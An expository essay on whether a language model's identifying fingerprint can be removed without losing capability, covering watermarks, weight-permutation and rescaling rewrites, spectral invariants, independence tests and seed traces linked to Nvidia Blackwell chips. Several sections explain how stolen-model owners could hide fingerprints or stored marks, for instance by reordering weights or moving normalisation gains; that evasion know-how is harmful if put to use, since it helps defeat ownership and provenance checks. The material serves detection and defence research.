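# Whether a model's identifying fingerprint can be separated from its capabilities

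## What a fingerprint is and what separating it would mean

A fingerprint of a neural network is any measurable property that distinguishes the network, or networks derived from it, from independently trained networks. Interest in fingerprints comes largely from disputes over ownership. Large language models are expensive to train but can be copied for almost nothing. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount this case in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, along with another from the same year, in which a team withdrew its model Llama3-V after outsiders noticed that it derived from another group's work.

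Someone who takes a model in this way wants its abilities and would rather remove whatever identifies it. Whether they can remove the fingerprint and keep the abilities depends on what the fingerprint is, where it is in the model and who is looking for it.

### Models and access to them

A neural network turns an input into an output using arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. Developers also merge models by combining their weights, and prune them by deleting weights that matter little. Lineage is the descent of one model's weights from another's in any of these ways.

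A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula converts the logits l into probabilities, p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i), and the program uses these to pick the next token. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which passes skills to the student without copying the teacher's weights.

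An examiner with a model's weights can inspect every number in it, while one without them must send questions through an interface, as a customer would, and work from the answers. Attackers, too, may have either the weights or only the answers. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes how an attacker who can only ask questions may still train a surrogate model on the answers, and notes that the original's mark is not guaranteed to transfer intact. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a comparison in which fingerprints taken from weights were much more reliable than those taken from answers, which vary from one sample to the next.

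### Natural fingerprints and planted marks

Some fingerprints are unintended results of ordinary training. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of six public models had written a passage. It was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Those six models had learned from different data, so the researchers then trained three smaller models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The three reached nearly identical benchmark scores, but the classifier still identified the right one 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This signal is faint, but it comes from single passages of a few hundred tokens, and combining many passages from one source could strengthen it.

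Owners add other fingerprints on purpose, and these are commonly called watermarks. One kind uses a trigger, a secret input that the marked model answers in a prearranged way. Another, the text watermark, biases word choice so that anyone with the secret key can detect the bias in whatever the model writes. According to Boenisch, triggers are possible because many networks have more weights than their task requires, which leaves room for an extra behaviour.

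Researchers use the term "fingerprint" inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that trigger methods are called "instructional fingerprinting" in one work and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They reserve "fingerprint" for identifying features that occur naturally in a model. Xu and colleagues use the word more broadly for both natural and inserted fingerprints, which they call "intrinsic" and "invasive".

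Xu and colleagues also list the requirements for a good fingerprint: an examiner can read it reliably, it does not impair the model, it survives changes such as fine-tuning and merging, outsiders cannot spot it, and unrelated models do not show it. For planted marks, these requirements are in some tension. The owner wants to add the mark with almost no loss of utility, meaning how well the model does its job as measured by scores on chosen benchmarks, but wants nobody else to be able to remove it with a similarly small loss.

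### Detection as a statistical test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a detectable text watermark. Before the model chooses each token, the owner's software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into two halves and adds a small constant to the logits of the favoured half. This makes favoured words more likely when many would fit, but changes little when only one fits, because that word's logit is still far above the rest. In this scheme, the split changes with the preceding token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) sets out a simpler variant that uses one fixed list as the key throughout.

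Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 130 from the favoured half. A writer who knew nothing of the key would land there about half the time, so the expected count is 100. The variance of that count is 200 × ½ × ½ = 50. The test statistic is the surplus divided by the standard deviation:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which an unmarked text should pass about three times in 100,000. For a 200-token text, this means roughly 128 favoured tokens, so a text with 130 just passes. Texts from their marked model averaged 159.5, and the test caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were mostly predictable passages where the model had little choice of words. The false-alarm rate is an approximation. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the z-score yields more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts, and an exact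 binomial test is valid only if each token's place on the list is drawn independently.

With a random key, the owner can calculate how unmarked text should behave. This isn't possible with natural fingerprints, so examiners measure how often unrelated models match by accident and set a threshold that keeps such false matches acceptably rare. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send two models the same random prompts and count how often both predict the same next token. They argue that no fixed percentage of agreement proves descent, because fine-tuning may be light or heavy and unrelated models also agree by coincidence. They therefore compare the suspect with a set of control models too, and conclude that it descends from its alleged parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more than with every control. On benchmarks of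 more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the test's positive results were correct.

A false-match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons the examiner makes. At a rate of 1%, a search through 2,000 unrelated models would produce about 20 false matches. Larger searches therefore need a higher threshold for declaring a match. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported a search of published weights for traces of the random numbers they started from. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, enough for chance alone to produce a match of about 8 standard deviations. The strongest matches for the six models in question ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

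The controls must also resemble the case being tested. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) applied detectors to long conversations using thresholds set on fresh ones. The detectors flagged honest models at rates of up to 100%, because a model's replies change with the earlier conversation. Most methods for tracing a model's descent rely on empirically chosen thresholds or trained classifiers, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), so they are exposed to this kind of error.

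### A definition of separability

Let M be a model, D(M) the score a detector gives it, τ the threshold above which the examiner declares a match, and U(M) the model's utility. The fingerprint is separable at cost c if there is an affordable change T such that

D(T(M)) < τ  and  U(T(M)) ≥ U(M) − c.

If M scores 80 on a set of benchmarks and c is 2 points, the changed model must drop below the detection line and still score 78 or more. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) set the closest precedent in *SoK*, a systematic study of watermarks in image classifiers. They call a removal attack effective if the resulting model stays highly accurate and loses the mark, and efficient if the attack takes little compute compared with training a new model.

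The word "affordable" matters here because without it, every fingerprint would be separable without losing capability. Anyone with enough money and data can discard M and train an equally good model from scratch, and a fair detector has to treat that new model as unmarked. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) includes this requirement in its formal definition of a watermark. A party with the resources to train independently must be able to pass as unmarked, so a mark can be unremovable only for parties with fewer resources.

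In practice, experimenters test whether a fingerprint can be separated by giving the attacker a limited budget. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, allows one hour, about the time it takes to train the model anew. Removal succeeds if the model's test accuracy stays above 82% while the mark's accuracy falls below 30%. Adversarial training (training on deliberately distorted inputs) brought a mark in the model's answers below 30% in about nine minutes and lowered the model's accuracy by 3.72 points. A second mark, in the weights, was still fully readable after the hour. Whether a fingerprint can be separated therefore depends on the model, the detector and the budget, and an attack that defeats one detector may not defeat another.

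*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) measures utility as average accuracy relative to the original model on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. Damage to skills outside those four areas would not show up in this measure.

### Erasing, hiding, forging and adding

Erasing a fingerprint means removing it from the model. Hiding it is less demanding, because the fingerprint can stay in the model as long as the examiner cannot detect it. Nasery and colleagues study hosts who run a fingerprinted model behind an interface and filter the questions or alter the answers so that the owner's test fails. This satisfies the definition above for a detector that sees only answers, but an inspection of the weights would still reveal the fingerprint.

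Forging means reproducing a fingerprint in another model. An innocent developer's model could then appear to be stolen, or a thief could claim to be the rightful owner, so Boenisch recommends tying a mark to the owner's identity, for instance with a digital signature. Adding a mark to one's own model requires raising D above τ while lowering U by no more than c. Even if the owner can do this, an attacker may not be able to remove the mark within the same limit on lost U, because the owner knows the key and the attacker usually does not.

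### Why the two should come apart, and why they might not

Suppose a detector falsely matches 1% of independently trained models that are as capable as M. The other 99% score below the threshold despite being equally capable. A property fully determined by capability would appear in all of these models, so it could not identify any of them. Any fingerprint good enough to identify M is therefore one that an equally capable model can lack. This argument requires a comparison with models of equal capability, because a detector tested only on weaker models might be detecting capability. The three models that Suzuki and colleagues trained from different seeds meet this requirement well, since their scores barely differed.

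Capability determines much of a model's behaviour, and more of it as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even across companies and designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Either the two have an undisclosed connection, or unrelated models can agree closely enough to complicate fingerprinting.

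The method in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) discards every question that the source model answers correctly, because unrelated models share right answers. Among the remaining questions, it prioritizes those where an unrelated model seldom gives the same wrong answer. On 40 questions chosen this way, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39, and an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. The model's identifying features were mostly its errors, which are hard to describe as part of its skill.

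The argument for coupling is that, although equally capable unmarked models exist, turning M into one may take a lot of work. A network computes intermediate features on the way to its output, and the task and the fingerprint may depend on the same features. If they do, any change that weakens the fingerprint also damages performance on the task, and repairing that damage may take nearly as much work as training a new model. Some designers try to create this dependence with an entangled mark, a planted mark trained to use the same features as the task. *DeepTracer* (2025), which deliberately couples its mark to the task, reports that the mark survived fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) for as long as the model remained usable. Those are standard removal methods, and an attacker who knows the design may find an easier one.

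### Three places where a fingerprint can sit

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same outputs, so a model's weights can hold information that its outputs do not reveal. Unemployment Labs recovered traces of starting values from the weights alone. Under the definition, this sort of fingerprint is separable in principle, because a function-preserving rewrite changes the weights without changing any output and so loses no utility. It remains unsettled whether such a rewrite can change the particular statistic that the examiner computes.

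A fingerprint can also consist of behaviour on inputs that no user sends, such as triggers with prearranged answers. Benchmarks do not contain these triggers either, so a model could in principle lose the prearranged answers without any change in its score. The difficulty for an attacker is finding the triggers, since they are secret and the possible inputs are practically endless.

The remaining place for a fingerprint is the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, such as its prose style, a text watermark, or the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues collect. Coupling between fingerprint and capability is most plausible here, because an attacker has to change what users receive. But the change need not make the model worse. Two sentences can be equally good without sharing a word, and a model that stopped making its characteristic mistakes would be both harder to recognise and more accurate.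 To achieve that, the attacker would have to correct errors across a large range of questions, without knowing which forty the owner has picked.

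## Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs

An examiner who has the weights of two models could compare them number by number. This catches someone who copied the weights directly, but not someone who rewrote the copied weights in a way that keeps the model's outputs the same. A very small network shows how such a rewrite works.

### A network with two neurons

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and passes the result on through one outgoing weight:

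f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

For the input (1, 1) the output is 2·3 + 4·2 = 14. For (2, −1) the first neuron contributes nothing and the second contributes 4·7 = 28.

Now swap the two neurons. Then multiply the incoming weights of the neuron that used to come first by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

g(x) = 4·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + 0.2·ReLU(10x₁ + 20x₂)

The outputs are again 14 and 28. They match the original outputs for every other input too, because the order of a sum doesn't matter and ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z).

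Suppose the examiner lists the six weights in a fixed order, incoming weights first. The list was (1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 4) and is now (3, −1, 10, 20, 4, 0.2). Cosine similarity is 1 for proportional lists, such as a list and its untouched copy, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The swap alone lowers the similarity to 0.51, and the scaling lowers it further to 19.8 / (√35 × √526.04) ≈ 0.15.

Any positive factor would work in place of 10, so the number of equivalent networks is infinite. Even without scaling, Mistral 7B, an openly released language model, has about 2 to the power of 5.7 million equivalent orderings, according to Wood and Stringer (2026) in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*.

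### The same freedom in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers called the hidden vector. In Mistral 7B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each layer in turn reads the vector and adds something to it. Anyone with the weights can reorder the coordinates, and Wood and Stringer prove that the outputs stay the same as long as every matrix that reads or writes the vector is reordered in the same way. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, a small network much like the example above, whose neurons can be reordered separately.

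Attention, the part of a layer that draws information from other tokens, allows more elaborate rewrites. The layer multiplies the hidden vectors X by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. How much one token draws on another depends on the product

(X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

A rewriter can pick any invertible matrix C and replace the query matrix W_Q with W_Q C and the key matrix W_K with W_K C⁻ᵀ (the transposed inverse). C then cancels in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For example, the rewriter can double every query weight and halve every key weight. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the token receives, and the same method replaces them with W_V C and C⁻¹W_O. A layer contains several attention heads, and each can have its own C.

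In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) tried a reordering on OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The absolute changes in the query weights summed to 2.7 million, but no logit on a ten-token test input changed by as much as 0.0001.

Two components limit these rewrites. One is rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. A matrix C on the query and key side has to be compatible with all these rotations, so it can rotate or rescale each pair but can't mix pairs. In a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves C with 128 adjustable numbers, an angle and a scale for each of the 64 pairs, instead of 16,384. The encoding doesn't act on values and outputs, so C stays unrestricted there.

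The other limit is normalisation, though it is weaker than the analysis in *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests. Before each block, many models divide the hidden vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, the gain. *AWM* shows that a rewriter can still reorder the coordinates, flip their signs or scale the whole vector without changing the outputs, by adjusting the gains to match. It argues that other rotations generally fail, because they mix coordinates with different gains. But a rewriter can first multiply the gains into the matrices applied to the normalised vector and set all the gains to 1. Any rotation then works, because rotating a vector doesn't change its root mean square.

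### Raw comparisons and stored bits

Fingerprints that compare raw weights work poorly when the weights have been rewritten in these ways. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reordered and rescaled the weights of a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, then compared the result with the original using statistics of the separate attention matrices. The similarity score was 0.2585, far below their threshold of 0.85 for declaring two models related.

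Ownership marks stored as bits in chosen weights are vulnerable in the same way, because the program that recovers them reads each bit from a fixed position. Wood and Stringer hid data in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, using published techniques such as setting the signs or the lowest-order byte of selected weights. After they reordered the weights across the whole network, the data was unreadable in every trial. An earlier method that reorders weights only within individual components never removed data from the table of token vectors. Wood and Stringer were trying to neutralise hidden malware, but their reordering would also make an ownership mark stored at fixed positions unreadable.

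Reordering the columns hides such a mark without erasing it, because every number is still in the file. An owner who kept the original can match the shuffled columns to the old ones and read the bits again, although the match itself is better evidence of copying than the bits are.

Reordering the weights reduces utility very little, though the loss isn't exactly zero on real hardware. Computers round each intermediate result, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. With 16-bit arithmetic, the reordered model's top next-token prediction matched the original's at 98.75% of positions for TinyLlama and 97.06% for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. On TinyLlama, reordering changed the outputs less than three mild forms of quantisation did, and Wood and Stringer report that the change disappears at higher precision.

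### Invariants

Examiners have responded by looking for invariants, which are quantities computed from the weights that a given class of rewrites cannot change. For example, in the two-neuron network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives (2, 4) and (12, −4) both before and after the rewrite, though in a different order.

The corresponding quantities in attention are matrix products:

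(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

(W_V C)(C⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O

Reordering the hidden vector still moves the entries of these products around. If the matrix P reorders the vector, a product M becomes P M Pᵀ. The examiner can avoid this problem by using the singular values of M, the amounts by which M stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the axes doesn't change these amounts. When Wang and colleagues computed their score from the singular values of the products, the rewritten Llama 2 scored 0.9761 instead of 0.2585.

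SELF adds a second invariant, built from the product taken the other way round, W_QᵀW_K. The reordering cancels in this product because PᵀP is the identity. C changes the product from X to CᵀXC⁻ᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn).

These proofs cover only the rewrites they name, and other exact rewrites exist, including one that uses the gains. For example, a layer might have two coordinates, with both gains equal to 1 and W_Q and W_K both equal to the identity matrix. Multiplying the first gain by 10 and dividing the first row of both matrices by 10 leaves every query and key unchanged, but it changes the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0.01. The published formulas of *Ghost in the Transformer* and *SELF* use the matrices without the gains, so this rewrite would change both fingerprints without reducing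 utility. Neither paper's tests of rewritten models include it. AWM's comparison of query and key matrices has the same weakness. The examiner can easily fix this by multiplying the gains into the matrices before comparing them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in HuRef, an earlier fingerprint based on weight products, which some rewrites evade without changing the model's outputs. The paper adds that nobody can list every such rewrite for a realistic network, which means that an invariant can be relied on only against the kinds of rewrites its designer considered.

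### How the invariants fare after further training

A thief is likely to change the model's outputs as well, by training it further or shrinking it. Proofs of exact invariance then no longer apply, and whether the fingerprint still identifies the model depends on how far it has drifted.

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, takes the largest singular values of both products in each layer, rescales them from 0 to 1, and measures the average squared difference between two models' values. If the models have different numbers of layers, it searches for the best pairing of layers. Wang and colleagues tested it on 55 pairs involving Llama 2 or Mistral 7B and reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed relatives and false matches, of 0.9867 out of 1. This score is somewhat inflated because they chose the threshold that maximized it on those same pairs. With the same threshold,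 the method also correctly classified all twelve pairs from two other model sizes.

To undo the rewrite, AWM first matches the columns of the two models' token tables, which reveals any reordering and sign flips. It then compares the models' query and key matrices with a similarity measure that ignores rotations within a head. Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of later change, and 90 unrelated pairs, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The unrelated pairs scored at most 1.5% similarity, while most direct fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored above 99%.

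Perfect separation on 150 pairs doesn't rule out errors. A method with no false matches in 90 independent comparisons could still have a true false-match rate of 3%, and these 90 comparisons aren't independent, because they come from just 20 models. The wide gap between the groups is more reassuring than the perfect score.

SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers and adds up the differences between two models to get a distance. In the main comparison, relatives of Llama 2 and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had distances below 21, while unrelated models were above 34. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF correctly judged whether models were related 99.6% of the time at a threshold of 24, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because accuracy peaked there.

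The three teams' weakest reported scores for different kinds of change are as follows. Upcycling expands a model by turning its feed-forward blocks into several alternative "experts".

| Method and scale | Continued training | Pruning | Merging | Upcycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostSpec: similarity, related above 0.85 | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| AWM: standard deviations from the unrelated average | 135 | 12 | not a test category | 150 |
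| SELF: distance, related below 24 | 20.98 | 23.25 | 2.19, with one merged model missed | no separate result |

Pruning does the most damage in all three rows. SELF's distance of 23.25, which is very close to the threshold, is for a Llama 2 model pruned to 1.3 billion weights without further training. Training the same pruned model further brought the distance back down to about 16.8. AWM's lowest score is for Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning a much larger model. The merged model that SELF failed to detect contained only a small share of its parent's weights, and the rival methods also failed to detect it.

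AWM was tested on the heaviest continued training. Its test set includes Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. AWM still scored that model 135 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, compared with 0.57 for HuRef.

Some matrices can be fingerprinted on their own. In many feed-forward blocks, a "gate" matrix feeds a curved function, so rescaling its neurons individually changes the output, and reordering them leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises this matrix with one number per layer. On 29 pairs of models, related pairs scored at least 0.91 and unrelated pairs at most 0.23. Moving the gains would also change the per-layer numbers.

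### Exact tests of independence

All the thresholds above come from experience with other models. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate the false-alarm rate, using the same reordering that defeats raw comparison.

The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, meaning that each model was trained from its own random starting weights. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds count as independent, as do a teacher and a student trained on the teacher's outputs from its own random start. A fine-tuned model and its parent are not independent, because they share starting weights.

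Standard methods for setting the starting weights and training a model treat every neuron alike, so a copy of model A with its neurons shuffled is exactly as probable a result of training as A itself. If model B is independent of A, A is no more likely than any shuffled copy to be the closest match to B. The examiner makes, say, 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar A and each copy are to B. If A is the most similar, the examiner gets an exact p-value of 1/100 without training any extra models.

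To get smaller p-values without millions of copies, the researchers match each neuron in A with its most similar counterpart in B, with no two neurons sharing a partner. For independent models, the matching is a random shuffle. For related models, neuron 1 in A tends to match neuron 1 in B, neuron 2 tends to match neuron 2, and so on. A rank correlation turns the strength of this pattern into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all layers.

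The team tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. The matching statistics gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for those pairs, the smallest numbers the software could handle. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training. To check for false alarms, the team trained two models from different starting weights on the same dataset, and the matching tests found no sign of a relationship.

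Any independent model B is guaranteed to produce a false alarm only at the stated rate, whatever its owner has done to its weights. But the owner of a stolen model can escape detection by shuffling its neurons so that neuron 1 no longer matches neuron 1 in the original.

For that case, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that uses the neurons' activity on real text. In the feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models, each neuron multiplies two values, a gate value and an "up" value. The test matches neurons between the models twice, once by gate values and once by up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. A thief who shuffles the gates has to shuffle the up values in the same way or the model breaks, though the researchers call this a conjecture and have no proof that it holds in general. Moving gains or rotating the hidden vector doesn't help the thief either, since the neurons'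 activity stays the same. Reversing the sign of every up value and of the weights applied to it also leaves the output unchanged, so the matching would need to ignore signs, as AWM's does.

The second test does not give an exact p-value, but its result behaved much like one in practice. It was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 across 141 independent pairs and was practically zero for every related pair.

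### Whether an invariant is tied to skill

An invariant that survives every exact rewrite can still change when the function changes a little. In the two-neuron network, lowering the outgoing weight of 4 to 3.9 changes the product from (12, −4) to (11.7, −3.9) and the output for (1, 1) from 14 to 13.8. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model can be changed enough to lose its fingerprint while remaining as useful as before.

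Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama with one billion weights to do its task while pushing its singular values away from the original's. They report that it was difficult to change the values much without hurting performance, and conclude that the values are "intrinsically tied to model functionality". They don't publish figures for how far the values moved or how much performance fell. A single failed attack on a small model is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

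In the SELF experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with full knowledge of the fingerprint, training the model to move away from the original while still predicting ordinary text. They tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After nine steps the model was badly degraded, but its distance from the original was still below 17, and it needed to reach 24 to pass as unrelated. In another version they tried to forge the fingerprint of Qwen2.5. By step 15, perplexity on one benchmark had reached 4,071, far above the 60 that the team considers unacceptable, and the model was still at a distance of about 6 from its true parent and 53 from its target.

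This shows that these attacks failed, but they may not have been good attacks. The evasion attack minimises the inverse of the distance, which has a slope a million times steeper at a distance of 0.01 than at 10. The attack therefore pushes the model hardest at the start and hardly at all near the threshold. Part of the damage could come from this uneven pressure rather than from any link between the fingerprint and the model's capabilities.

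Qwen2.5-Coder is evidence against a tight link between fingerprint and capabilities. Its distance from its parent is 20.98, greater than the sabotaged Llama 2's, yet it works well enough that Alibaba released it for programming. Nobody was trying to move its fingerprint. So a model can move most of the way to the threshold and stay useful, at least for its new purpose. This took 5.5 trillion tokens of training, more than twice what Llama 2 received in total, and a thief who could afford that would have little reason to steal a model.

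Zhu and colleagues tested a change that needs less compute. In a fine-tuned relative of Llama 2, they replaced one feed-forward block with a randomly initialized one and trained it to imitate the old block's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The second test linked the new block to the original Llama 2 every time, although the block had inherited no weights. It had evidently rebuilt similar neurons in learning the same function. The weakest result, a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, came from the one layer where the imitation had gone badly. For this statistic, the fingerprint does follow what a layer computes. But a thief only needs the whole model to stay capable, and the experiment did not test whether the fingerprint survives when individual layers are free to produce different outputs.

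## Traces of the random starting weights

The exact tests of independence work because a fine-tuned model and its parent share the random numbers that training began with. Those numbers hold no skill, and the three models that Suzuki and colleagues trained from different seeds performed similarly, scoring within 1.7 points of each other on five of six benchmarks and 3.6 points apart on the sixth. A detectable trace of the starting numbers would therefore identify a model without contributing to its capabilities. But training adjusts the weights many thousands of times, so it isn't obvious that any detectable trace remains.

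### How the seed and the chip determine the starting weights

The best evidence that traces of the starting weights remain is Will DePue's analysis for Unemployment Labs. It relies on a detail of how computers produce random numbers, which Owen (2026) explains with an analogy in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

The starting weights look random, but an algorithm generates them from a seed that determines them completely. To save time, a graphics chip splits the work among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, and the threads fill in the list of weights in rotation.

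Owen compares this to a team of writers who take turns filling a row of boxes, each using numbers from their own list. In a team of 48, the first writer fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. In a team of 40, the same writer fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. Each writer's list is the same in both teams, but after box 40 the numbers go into different boxes. Box 100, for example, gets the third number from writer 4's list in the larger team and from writer 20's list in the smaller one.

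For a large job, the software uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 cores (270,336 threads), and the newer Blackwell chips have either 148 (303,104 threads) or 152 (311,296 threads). By the rule above, the millionth weight comes from thread 188,992 on a Hopper chip and from thread 90,688 on a 148-core Blackwell. The same seed therefore gives different starting weights on different chips. Someone who knows the seed, the number of cores and the software settings can regenerate all the weights.

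### Matching the traces in finished models

Training leaves some starting weights almost unchanged. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary and looks up that row only when the token appears. If a token never appears in the training text, its row should stay close to its starting values. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that DePue reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit on a Blackwell B300, and that a Hopper H100 did not reproduce them.

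Most weights change, but DePue found that they keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. Even a weak relationship can be detected because there are so many weights. If n weights have a correlation of r with a candidate list of starting values, the match is about r√n standard deviations above chance. A correlation of 0.005 would be only 0.16 standard deviations above chance in a thousand weights, too little to detect, but 50 in 100 million.

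DePue tried candidate seeds and thread counts, kept the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern, and then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights left out of the search. DePue also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Chance does not plausibly explain these matches, even in a search of 6 trillion combinations. The largest of N independent chance results is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For this search that is 7.7, close to the figure of about 8 that Unemployment Labs gives. The strongest evidence for each of the six models that matched Blackwell was at least six times that, and even the weakest single test in the report reached 20 standard deviations.

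The method's results also agreed with the developer's public statement in all 24 cases where the developer had said what hardware it used. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra matched a 152-core chip, and its technical report lists such a chip for one phase of training. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained entirely on other kinds of chips.

The traces can also indicate whether one model was built from another. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so DePue suggests that it may be K3 with further training. Kimi K2.7-Code has Hopper-era weights except for one small part that matches a 148-core Blackwell, which suggests that Moonshot added a new component to an older model.

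A shared seed does not prove descent, though. People tend to pick memorable seeds, such as 42 or 123. If two laboratories used the same seed, software, type of chip and network dimensions, their models would start from identical weights without either having copied the other. An examiner would need to rule this out before accusing anyone of copying.

### Limits of the hardware evidence

The pattern identifies the chip that generated the starting weights. A developer could generate them on one machine and train the model on another, so Unemployment Labs treats the match as evidence of Blackwell training, but not proof. Owen points out that some press coverage said outright that the models were trained on the restricted chips. The weights also don't show where the chips were, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems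 in data centres abroad.

The only known alternative to Blackwell is AMD's MI300X, which produces the same layouts if it is configured to use 148 or 152 of its cores. DePue checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none. The same comparison was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue considers AMD very unlikely there too, because a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way.

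DePue published code and selected rows of weights for five models, so readers can rerun the comparisons, but Jones also cautions that doing so is not an independent replication. A full replication would have to match the PyTorch version and settings as well as the seed, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same random numbers across versions and platforms.

These doubts mostly concern export controls. They matter less for fingerprinting, because the starting weights would identify the model just as well if an AMD chip had generated them.

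### Why an untrained transformer prefers certain tokens

A trace of the seed might also appear in a model's activity. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token would come first about 0.002% of the time if all were equally likely. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first for 6.35% of the 1,024-token sequences. With a different seed, a different token came first for 10.2%.

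The effect was much weaker in a small model with the Llama 2 design, where the favourite token came first in at most 0.09% of sequences and changed with sequence length. So the seed does not always produce one stable favourite.

Li and colleagues trace the preference to the feed-forward blocks. Suppose two unrelated inputs pass through a layer of random weights followed by ReLU. Before ReLU, each input has produced a list of positive and negative values, and the two lists have nothing in common. After ReLU no value is negative, so the lists point partly in the same direction. If a is a standard normal value, the average of ReLU(a) is 1/√(2π) and the average of ReLU(a)² is 1/2. The cosine similarity between the two lists is therefore

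(1/√(2π))² / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The next matrix of random weights turns this common part into a direction that depends on the seed. A second layer raises the similarity to 0.49, and Li and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. With tanh, a function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically, the average similarity stays at zero.

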